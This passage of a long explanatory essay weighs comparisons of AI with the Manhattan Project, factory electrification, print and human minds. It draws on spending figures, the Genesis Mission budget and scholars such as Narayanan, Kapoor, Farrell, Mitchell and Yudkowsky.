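Both answers are correct. They differ because the American economy is about eight times larger than in 1944, even after inflation, and because step 2 uses the project's total cost while step 5 uses its peak year. The same $730 billion can produce four different multiples, depending on whether the comparison uses inflation-adjusted dollars or share of GDP, and total cost or the peak year. American GDP in 1944 was about $220 billion, so the peak year cost just under $0.9 billion then, or about $16 billion in today's money. The whole project cost about 0.9 percent of one year's GDP.

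| 2026 spending set against | In today's dollars | As a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Manhattan Project | About 20 times | About 2.5 times |
| The Manhattan Project's peak year | About 45 times | A little under 6 times |

A speaker can accurately say 45 times to make AI sound enormous, or two and a half times to calm people down. The peak year is the fairer comparison for an annual sum, because both cover one year. Whether to use dollars or share of GDP depends on the point. Dollars measure how much a buyer could get in goods and labour, while the share of GDP measures how much of its output a country is giving up. People usually mention the Manhattan Project to convey national effort, so the best short version is "about six times the peak year, as a share of the economy". That is smaller than 20 or 45 times, but still remarkable for companies in peacetime.

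### Why published figures disagree

Articles give different totals for the same year partly because they were published in different months. In January 2026, Fitzgerald put the same four companies' forecasts, with an estimate for Microsoft, at about $640 billion. By July the range was $720 to $745 billion.

What counts as AI makes a bigger difference. The $730 billion covers all the lasting assets these companies build or buy, including Amazon's warehouses. It also covers data centres abroad, so dividing it by American GDP is awkward. But it leaves out all other builders, such as xAI, whose Colossus computing cluster Berg and Ho mention.

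Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by starting from national statistics. Its researchers add up spending on data-centre construction, an estimate for networking equipment, and American companies' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. They assume that AI caused all the extra growth in computer spending, so their total may include some ordinary office computers. For networking, they put the American share of world spending at 70 percent, which they consider roughly in line with where the big companies invest. If the same share applies to the $730 billion, about $510 billion stays in the United States. That is 1.6 percent of GDP, or four times the Manhattan Project's peak share and twice Apollo's.

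Other estimates are higher because they look further ahead. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on estimates by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, published by the Brookings Institution. They put investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share, for eight years. This is a projection, though, and much of the money will go unspent if investors lose confidence.

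Reasonable choices therefore give a range of four to nine times the wartime peak share, with six as a fair figure for 2026. Under any of these choices, private spending on AI has passed both megaprojects by a wide margin.

### What the Genesis Mission has to spend

The Genesis Mission, which invokes the Manhattan Project, is far smaller. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) lists commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $128 billion a year with GDP at $32 trillion. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in a single year, that would be only 4 percent of the $128 billion. After adjusting for inflation, $5 billion is about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's total cost.

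In October, industry partners added $2.4 billion in computing resources and technology support, according to IANS. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and six other companies pledged the rest. Google's pledge equals less than seven hours of its capital spending this year. The contributions bring the total to about $7.4 billion, still under 6 percent of the benchmark. They are in kind, so their value depends on the prices the companies set for their own products.

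Part of the $5 billion in federal money may not be new, either. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting existing research funds to it.

The money is also spread thinly. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that it covers 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each. The Manhattan Project employed some 125,000 people at its peak, nearly one in a thousand Americans, according to Wellerstein. The same share today would be about 300,000 people. Genesis can draw on the Energy Department's 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, but these people already worked there, many on other things.

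Trump compared urgency and ambition, so none of this makes his sentence false. Kratsios's claim is harder to assess, since "resources" can include laboratories, supercomputers and data that the government has owned for years. But someone who takes "Manhattan Project" to imply a wartime budget will overestimate this one by a factor of about 25.

Berg and Ho's three features help to sort out what deserves the name:

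| Feature | Genesis Mission | Private companies in 2026 | Aschenbrenner's Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government starts it | Yes | No | Yes |
| It brings private computing together | Only a little, through pledges | No, the companies compete | Yes, through a merger |
| It spends 0.4 to 0.8% of GDP a year | No, about 0.02% | Yes, about 2.3% | Yes, if Congress pays trillions |

The government has the name and the companies have the money. Only Aschenbrenner's version has all three features, and it doesn't exist.

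### Why spending doesn't measure capability

All these figures describe what goes into AI, so they can't show how capable it is. The Manhattan Project's cost didn't measure the bomb's capability either. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for Roosevelt, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. The bomb wasn't five times better than he had promised, but it cost five times as much because the work was harder than he had expected.

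About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that made the explosive material, Wellerstein notes, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon. A project may therefore have a large budget because it needs a lot of some expensive material, and the budget may be a poor guide to how advanced the science is. The Soviet Union learned a good deal about the bomb from spies deep inside the project, without paying for the American programme.

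Spending on AI is only loosely related to AI capability, for several reasons. A rise in chip prices raises spending without adding computing power. Data centres also serve existing customers, so only part of their capacity goes to training better models. Better methods can produce a more capable model from the same chips, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that such improvements had contributed most of the recent gains. Berg and Ho add that a company can't jump straight to a model a thousand times larger, because it has to run many smaller trials first, and those take time however much it spends. The four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but that increase doesn't measure how much their models improved.

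Spending is still evidence of what AI companies expect. They know their own models in detail, and they are betting very large sums that the next ones will be worth the money. However, well-informed investors have been wrong about expensive technologies before.

### Secrecy and drift

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, wrote his critique in 2013, before the current AI boom. He noticed that almost every week someone called for a new Manhattan Project, for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. He asks what such calls would mean if people took them seriously.

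A Manhattan Project for AI, if it followed the original, would above all mean secrecy. Nobody could have called publicly for the original project, because its security officers would have silenced them. Officials kept Congress out and turned away members who asked what the money was for. While fewer than a dozen people controlled wartime policy on the bomb, its purpose changed. Scientists who feared a German bomb began the work to create a deterrent, but planners came to assume that the United States would use the weapon, and the target became Japan. The country ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy.

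Defenders of the official comparisons can reply that they are meant to convey the Manhattan Project's urgency, not its secrecy. The White House announced Genesis to the press, and Trump's order requires a yearly report on its progress. For most Americans, "Manhattan Project" probably means little more than a large, urgent government effort. That is a fair defence of Wright and Trump, but it implies that the phrase conveys very little information.

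Aschenbrenner can't use this reply, because secrecy is one of the things he wants. Wellerstein's history is awkward for him because secrecy hid the project from Congress and the public but failed to hide it from Stalin. Aschenbrenner could answer that start-ups would lose their secrets even faster, which seems likely. He could also point out that Wellerstein accepts a new Manhattan Project in one case, a threat on the scale of a Nazi atomic bomb. The two then disagree about whether AI is such a threat, and the comparison can't settle that, because anyone who makes it already assumes that AI is that dangerous.

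### The missing test explosion

Joseph Martin, a historian of science, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, argued in 2019 that the atomic bomb depended on five unusual conditions, none of which properly applied to AI. Physicists had done the basic science before 1942. The engineers had a well-defined problem. Refugees from Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists, and the war let the government set almost all of them to work on one goal. The state provided nearly unlimited money, and fear of a German bomb motivated the work.

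The point about money is the most outdated. Martin and Halina wrote that the whole world might invest on that scale in AI over several decades. In the third quarter of 2026, four companies spent the price of a Manhattan Project about every 16 days. But the claim still holds for governments, as the Genesis budget shows.

Researchers still lack a theory of intelligence, but since 2019 they have made models far more capable, largely by training bigger ones on more data with more chips. This is also a reasonable answer to their objection that a crash programme was a risky investment while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Engineers can use a method that keeps working without having a theory of why it works. Some of the risk remains, since a method that nobody fully understands could also stop working without much warning.

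The strongest remaining objection to the comparison is that advanced AI has no defined end product. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, showed in July 1945 that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, so the race to AGI that the Commission asked Congress to fund has no clear end point. The goal to "double the productivity and impact" of science is hardly clearer, because people measure scientific productivity in many ways.

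Supporters of Genesis might answer that Trump's order breaks the goal down by requiring the Energy Secretary to list at least 20 challenges within 60 days. Some of these could have clear tests, such as whether a fusion plant produces more power than it uses. This improves the programme, but having so many separate goals makes it less like the Manhattan Project. The comparison with Apollo is even weaker, because Apollo's goal was so plain that anyone with a television could see whether the astronauts had reached it.

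Officials now fear China as their predecessors feared Germany, and the idea of an "AI race" has its supporters. The Manhattan Project gives them weaker support than it seems to, because Germany explored the idea of a bomb but never committed the people or money to build one. The Americans had no way of knowing this, and their urgency was reasonable, but the case still shows how badly a government can misjudge a competitor's secret programme.

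Martin and Halina do accept one likeness. The people who build AI may have as little say over its use as the physicists had over the bomb. The Manhattan Project succeeded only in the sense that it produced a device. In the Franck Report, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and predicted much of the arms race that followed, but the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina would rather compare AI with the electrical grid, which spread piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, though they admit that this comparison lacks flair.

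### Public release and private owners

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, compares how the two technologies are used once they are built. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the weapon does its damage directly, whereas AI companies release their products to the public and the harm comes later, when some users use them maliciously. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". People who picture AI as a finished bomb under guard will overlook most of those who could misuse it.

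One reply is that the Manhattan Project comparison is about how to build AI, and a guarded government programme is an obvious way to prevent public release. AI's dependence on scarce chips would make such control easier, at least for the largest models. This reply works for Aschenbrenner's proposal but is much weaker for Genesis, whose organisers want AI to spread through American science as fast as possible.

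Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving individuals enormous responsibility. She means company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who decide when to release a model. Aschenbrenner makes the same complaint in his remark about random CEOs, but he would hand control to the government. That would not necessarily divide the responsibility among more people, since the US government gives one person the power to launch nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that arrangement, according to polling that Gibbons cites.

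AI differs even more sharply from the Manhattan Project in who owns the technology. Poneman (2024) observed in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all private, so governments have lost the chance to monopolise AI. A South China Morning Post commentary on Genesis describes the American state's shift from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant". Companies such as Chrysler and DuPont also worked on the bomb, but as contractors on a federal project. The October pledges reversed that relationship, with AI companies providing computing resources for the government's science programme.

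CSIS's account of the Army offers a partial answer, since a state can contribute a great deal by creating the right conditions for others' work. But in 1945 the government also took possession of the bombs, whereas a government that supplies power and security to AI companies today has no such claim on their models.

Economic historian Adam Tooze thinks ownership changes the character of the enterprise, an argument he made in the Financial Times in October 2026 and summarised in his newsletter. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that the Manhattan Project belonged to ascetic bomb-makers struggling with their consciences, while today's AI runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash.

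The spending figures support him. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, all of it public money, and a president could have stopped it with an order. AI investment takes several times that share, and shareholders, lenders and builders all depend on its continuing. The comparison therefore misleads people about how easily anyone could stop it. Governments have closed or restricted profitable industries before, so a high cost doesn't make stopping impossible, but the wartime precedent gives no idea of how high that cost would be.

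Tooze also complains that such analogies console people, because they know that governments managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. Speakers mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he argues, and so underestimate both the danger and the novelty of the present. His criticism fits the officials well, since Trump's order calls the project "instrumental to our victory in World War II" and Wright recalls a nation answering a call.

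This criticism is less fair to the comparison in general. Wellerstein, Martin and Halina use the same history to disturb their readers, recalling the bombs dropped on civilians and the arms race that scientists foresaw. Gibbons notes that people also cite nuclear weapons to convey the risk of human extinction. Tooze relies on familiar stories too. He suggests imagining *Dr Strangelove* combined with Gordon Gekko, the ruthless financier of the film *Wall Street*, and a dash of *The Big Short*. These references evoke recklessness and greed as selectively as the officials evoke victory.

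## Advanced AI compared with earlier technologies

Martin and Halina rejected the Manhattan Project as a model for AI and preferred the electrical grid. Many economists, social scientists and computer scientists similarly compare AI with electricity, the steam engine and printing, or with institutions such as markets and bureaucracies. They think comparing it with minds overstates what it does and how quickly it will change things. Economists call electricity and steam general-purpose technologies because they are used across the whole economy and change it over decades.

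Comparing AI to electricity still implies that its effects will be large, since electricity changed almost every industry. The comparison also implies that these effects will arrive slowly, and that AI is a tool people use rather than an agent that acts. The evidence on pace comes largely from one well-documented episode.

### How electricity reached the factory floor

A factory of the early 1880s usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how this power source turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant.

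Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first drove machinery with it a year later.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probable first use |
| 1899 | Under 5 percent |
| 1909 | 25 percent |
| 1920 | More than steam |
| 1929 | About 78 percent |

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In some textile mills, one motor drove over a thousand looms. During the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Finally, owners put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes overhead, and build lighter roofs. An engineering professor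 reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

Cheaper power was a minor reason for factories to switch to electric drive. Energy made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large saving on coal made little difference. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

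The benefit of electrification came late. In the figures Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half over the next ten years. Factories made 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with about 5 percent fewer hours of labour, so output per hour rose by 72 percent.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, which the web page *The Dynamo & the Computer* summarises. Owners had steam plants that still worked and no reason to scrap them. Those who added motors to old shafting had two sets of equipment, which lowered their measured productivity. The big savings required new buildings, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design them site by site. Their knowledge spread to competitors, so nobody profited much from learning first. Productivity growth in manufacturing was five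 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David statistically linked about half of that difference to electric motors.

David was responding to the economist Robert Solow, who had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, or electric generators. He didn't think the parallel was exact. Computers might take even longer to raise productivity, because a firm's data and procedures don't wear out as buildings do, so nothing forces the firm to redesign them. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) also named a common error, "technological presbyopia", in which enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles directly ahead.

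A single episode can show why a technology might take a long time to be adopted, but not how long the next one will take. American manufacturers needed forty years to wear out their old buildings, and most firms adopting AI don't have to replace a building.

### "AI as normal technology"

The best-known version of the argument about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect its economic effects to be transformative but to take decades, because AI methods, AI applications and the adoption of those applications advance at different speeds.

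Arvind Narayanan has since divided the process into four stages. His World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | What to measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | How much users gain in trials | Models that are capable but unreliable |
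| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

Most comparisons of AI with minds rely on the first row. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. In a 2026 paper, he, Sayash Kapoor and others propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that is right nine times out of ten may be worth little to a firm that can't tell which answers are wrong.

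In an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan used software to explain why adaptation takes longest. If AI could write a large business program from a single prompt, developers would make a different one for each client, or even each team, instead of forcing thousands of clients to work around the same program. This is the same kind of change as removing the shafts from factories, and he expects it to take decades, whatever happens to the models, because it requires people to rethink what business software is.

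Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption concerns the gap between access to AI and use of it. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the figure was under 7 percent among paying users. Surveys find that most American doctors use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024.

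Those numbers are old for AI, and one of them also supports the opposing view. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as proof that building good products matters. But it also means that one company removed a barrier to adoption for hundreds of millions of people with a single release, which no electricity company could do for a factory.

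According to the World Bank slides, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan says this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours shows that this estimate assumes an hour of work with AI produces about 25 percent more than an hour without it. The economic effect depends almost entirely on the hours of use and the gain per hour, so the number of users is a poor measure of it.

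The label "normal" has caused confusion. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, predicts "constructive misinterpretation", since readers will object that nothing about generative AI seems normal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They deny being sceptics and say they could be mistaken for sceptics only in Silicon Valley. But readers who take "normal" to mean "ordinary" will think Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of AI than they do.

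### Print, markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy are better precedents for AI models than electricity is. Print passes on what other people have thought, whereas steam and electricity affected culture without transmitting it. Markets and bureaucracies also condense information. A price is useful because it leaves out most of the detail. It reflects a failed harvest or a strike at the port, for example, so a buyer doesn't need to know about either.

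On this account, a language model is a similar summary of a vast amount of human writing that people can also query and rework. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician who co-wrote the article, describes the models as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds. Farrell and colleagues emphasise the people whose work went into a model, whereas Amodei compares advanced AI to geniuses in a data centre.

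They say that viewing AI as a cultural technology increases its potential impact, since print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They leave open whether AI will match print. The comparison also suggests that large models may serve common cases well and rare ones badly, and make culture more uniform. Central banks similarly reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008. Print eventually acquired editors and libel laws, and banking acquired deposit insurance, but only because people worked for them.

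Maas's catalogue of AI analogies for the Institute for Law & AI lists markets, bureaucracies and democracies under what AI *is*, and the new electricity under what AI is used for. Both kinds of comparison can therefore be right at once, so a person could believe that AI resembles a library and that firms will take as long to adopt it as they took to adopt electric motors.

Henry Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that expecting large models to become agents with their own motives is a category error, and they place AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago and has not ended.

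The cultural argument is a good account of where a model's knowledge comes from and whom it affects, but a weaker argument that the model's ability is limited. Human mathematicians also learn from libraries, and nobody concludes that they can only retrieve. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models would be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. AI systems have since proved new theorems, which is hard to describe as retrieval unless the word also covers combining old ideas into new ones. The article allows for this by suggesting that models could reveal connections no single person could see. But if retrieval includes new mathematics, a listener can't infer much from the word about how capable the system is.

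### What changes when people call a model a mind

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with how using the word "mind" affects people. *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024), also published in Science, begins with neural-network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski's comparison of the arrival of language models to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could communicate "in an eerily human way".

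Mitchell worries that people who think of a model as a mind give it tests designed for humans, such as bar exams and IQ tests, and read the scores as they would a person's. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably also follow a conversation with a client and notice a missing page, because human abilities tend to occur together. This may not be true of a model, and its training data may have included questions similar to those on the test, so each further ability needs its own evidence. Mitchell also worries that a user who takes the model for a knowledgeable colleague may trust it and stop checking its work. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) cites Mitchell for this point and adds that a poor metaphor can also lead people to use AI too little.

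According to an essay published by the National Education Policy Center, which builds on Mitchell, people who describe a chatbot's output as "writing" or "counselling" may come to expect less of human writers and counsellors.

This argument is strong for exam scores but weaker for finished work, because a system that produces a correct proof has shown directly that it can. Mitchell seems to accept this in a later essay, *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, which lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing scientific problems among AI's achievements. The essay also mentions the "overriding narrative" that true artificial intelligence has arrived.

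Comparing AI with tools can also mislead people about how much to trust it. A calculator is almost never wrong, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as a "calculator for words" has less reason to check its answers than someone who thinks of it as an intern.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper on whether language models could be too big. The paper predates ChatGPT, and much of it is about energy consumption and careless use of training data. The comparison now understates AI's abilities, since AI can write working programs and a parrot can only repeat phrases.

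Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, have since turned to other criticisms. In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, published in June, Bender (2026) objects to the term "AI" itself. Bender calls it a marketing term from the start, because the organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth needed a label that would unite their varied problems, appeal to a funder and separate them from a rival field. Gebru argued in a 2024 article with Émile Torres that engineers should build systems for defined purposes instead of pursuing AGI. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote a 2025 paper against building fully autonomous AI agents, arguing that the risks grow as people hand over more control. This concern about systems that act would make little sense if they were only parrots.

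### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Comparisons with the same earlier technologies can make AI look larger than any of these scholars intend. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said at a televised MSNBC and Recode event in January 2018 that AI was "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire". He repeated the claim without the "I dunno" on the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023. In 2018 he also said that fire kills people and that humanity had to learn to overcome its downsides, but few people repeat that part. Nobody can test the ranking, because "profound" has no unit of measurement and people have used fire for hundreds of thousands of years.

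Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in a Guardian interview published in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution – and maybe 10 times faster". The tenfold speed matches Amodei's guess that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

"Ten times bigger" and "ten times faster" than the Industrial Revolution are both ambiguous unless one specifies what to measure. The usual dates for Britain's Industrial Revolution are about 1760 to 1840, and economic historians estimate that income per person rose by very roughly half over those 80 years. "Ten times bigger" could mean ten times that gain, which would make people six times as rich. It could also mean ten such revolutions in succession, each raising incomes by half, which would make people about 58 times as rich.

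| Reading | Time taken | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| The British original | 80 years | 0.5% a year |
| Ten times the gain, in a tenth of the time | 8 years | 25% a year |
| Ten revolutions in a row, in a tenth of the time | 8 years | 66% a year |
| Ten revolutions in a row, at ten times the original growth rate | 80 years | 5% a year |

The last row is correct because a place ten times as far away takes just as long to reach at ten times the speed. Growth of 5 percent a year is fast, and China exceeded it for three decades after 1980. At 25 percent, incomes would double about every three years, and at 66 percent every 16 months, which no country has come close to sustaining. Most listeners probably imagine something like the middle rows without realising how extreme they are.

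By Narayanan's figures, if workers used AI for every hour of work and produced 25 percent more in each, the total gain would be 25 percent, or about half of one Industrial Revolution. A gain the size of ten Industrial Revolutions would require new products, new science and a great deal of physical construction, in addition to doing existing tasks somewhat faster.

The same method gives an estimate of the timing. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine (cited in IMF 2025). A tenth of that is six years, which would end in late 2028 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Electricity took about 40 years, and a tenth of that would end in late 2026. Hassabis could fairly answer that he was talking about the effects of AGI, so neither period has begun.

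A longer estimate of the Industrial Revolution's length also changes what "ten times faster" means. Farrell and Shalizi count two centuries so far, and a tenth of that is 20 years. By that count, AI's changes would take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

### One revolution, three purposes

Political and religious leaders prefer the Industrial Revolution without the multiplier, and they draw very different lessons from it.

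In an October 2023 speech, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said AI would bring a change as far-reaching as the Industrial Revolution, electricity or the internet. He was about to host an international summit on AI safety. Because he expected such a large change, he wanted to study the risks, and he announced a government institute that would test AI models.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke of a new industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine or Bessemer steel. He warned that it would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators.

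Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 letter on labour and capital. He said the Church now faced another industrial revolution and developments in AI that challenged human dignity, justice and labour.

All three chose real features of the same history. Inventors needed room to experiment, factories injured people, and wages lagged behind output for decades. The comparison conveys that the matter is important, but the policy comes from the speaker. It also reassures people a little, because their countries came through industrialisation, often much richer.

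### What a dynamo could not do

People who compare AI with minds object that no earlier technology acted on its own or did research. Dynamos didn't suggest better factory layouts, and printing presses didn't write pamphlets. Amodei's virtual biologist would choose its own experiments, and an AI that improved AI would speed up the process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the slow arrival of AI's effects that AI continues the line of earlier technologies, and conclude that it must therefore be normal. According to the essay, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a slow start is compatible with an unprecedented result. The essay's writer, who publishes on Substack as oliviahelens, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but considers that the wrong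 question.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, considers self-improvement the central disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges inside a relatively isolated laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress depends on repeated contact with real users, and that a laboratory on its own would run out of things to learn from. They add that an AI can't remove obstacles such as regulation by improving its own design. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely known. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They wrote in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to that. The footnote has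 become more important since then because AI systems have begun to do original research, at least in mathematics.

David attributes part of the forty-year delay to a shortage of knowledge. Few people could design an electric factory, and they learned slowly, one building at a time. AI that can design and plan might supply that kind of knowledge to every customer at once, which electricity could not do. But AI can't pass laws or make a working steam plant wear out sooner. The electric precedent is therefore a good guide to AI where firms are waiting for buildings, budgets or permission, but not where they are waiting for expertise.

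The claim that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies is harder to defend than the claim about pace. Farrell and colleagues can point out that people have always treated markets and states as if they had intentions. But an AI agent, unlike a market, can accept an instruction and return a finished program the same day. Someone supervising it needs to ask what it is trying to do, even if the answer comes from statistics, and the comparison with print doesn't prompt that question.

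### Predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits forecasting, unlike chess, so extra computation soon stops helping. Alexander replies that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Tournaments can settle the forecasting dispute fairly quickly, because forecasts can be checked against events.

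Their economic prediction is looser. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035, saying such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. A forecast of "decades" also can't be proved wrong for a long time. Flat productivity figures in 2026 would fit either a technology that is about to transform the economy, as electricity was in 1910, or one that never will.

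The history of factory electrification suggests sharper tests of the analogy with AI. Firms that reorganise their work around AI should gain much more than firms that only buy it, just as factories benefited from electric motors once they had removed the drive shafts. Output per unit of capital should fall while companies pay for data centres alongside their existing systems, and recover later. Employment in professions exposed to AI should change more slowly than AI's test scores suggest. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and he doesn't attribute this to anything radiologists do better than AI.

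Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their benchmarking project into an early-warning system that reports when AI agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say that reaching those thresholds would put their theory under much more strain. The comparison with electricity will have been a good guide if agents pass a threshold in law or accounting and the share of working hours that involves AI stays at a few percent for years, but not if output in the field doubles within a year or two, before firms and regulators have had time to reorganise.

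## The view that comparisons with humans understate AI

Many writers who fear that people will lose control of AI think that comparing it with humans understates its capability, whereas Narayanan, Kapoor and Farrell think that comparing it with minds exaggerates it. These writers accept that AI is a kind of mind, but they think even "genius" understates it, because the cleverest human may be far below the highest intelligence possible. When they compare people with advanced AI, they usually liken people to animals.

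### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes a drawing he used in lectures, which shows intelligence as a line. It starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then reaches the village idiot and Einstein, who are almost touching, and continues a long way to the right, toward greater intelligence. Most people picture a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds they deal with.

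Yudkowsky argues from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he attributes Einstein's advantage to "engine tweaks". The difference in design between either man and a chimpanzee is far greater.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's drawing, which placed Einstein close to the village idiot on a line of intelligence, at a conference in 2006. He said that Einstein belonged far off to the right, which left Yudkowsky speechless. The line has no unit, so both placements could be right. Einstein and the village idiot are close together in brain design but very far apart in what they contributed to physics. A reader's comment in *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model* attributes Hofstadter's attitude to a deep respect for human intelligence, which suggests that he cared more about the achievement than the anatomy.

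The drawing also implies that a steadily improving machine should pass quickly from the village idiot to Einstein, since the two are so close together. Sam Altman's school comparison fits this fairly well. AI took 64 years from the Dartmouth project of 1956 to reach his high-school student, with GPT-3 in 2020, and five more to reach his PhD-level expert. However, Altman made the comparison while launching a product, and AI has improved too unevenly for one point on a line to represent it.

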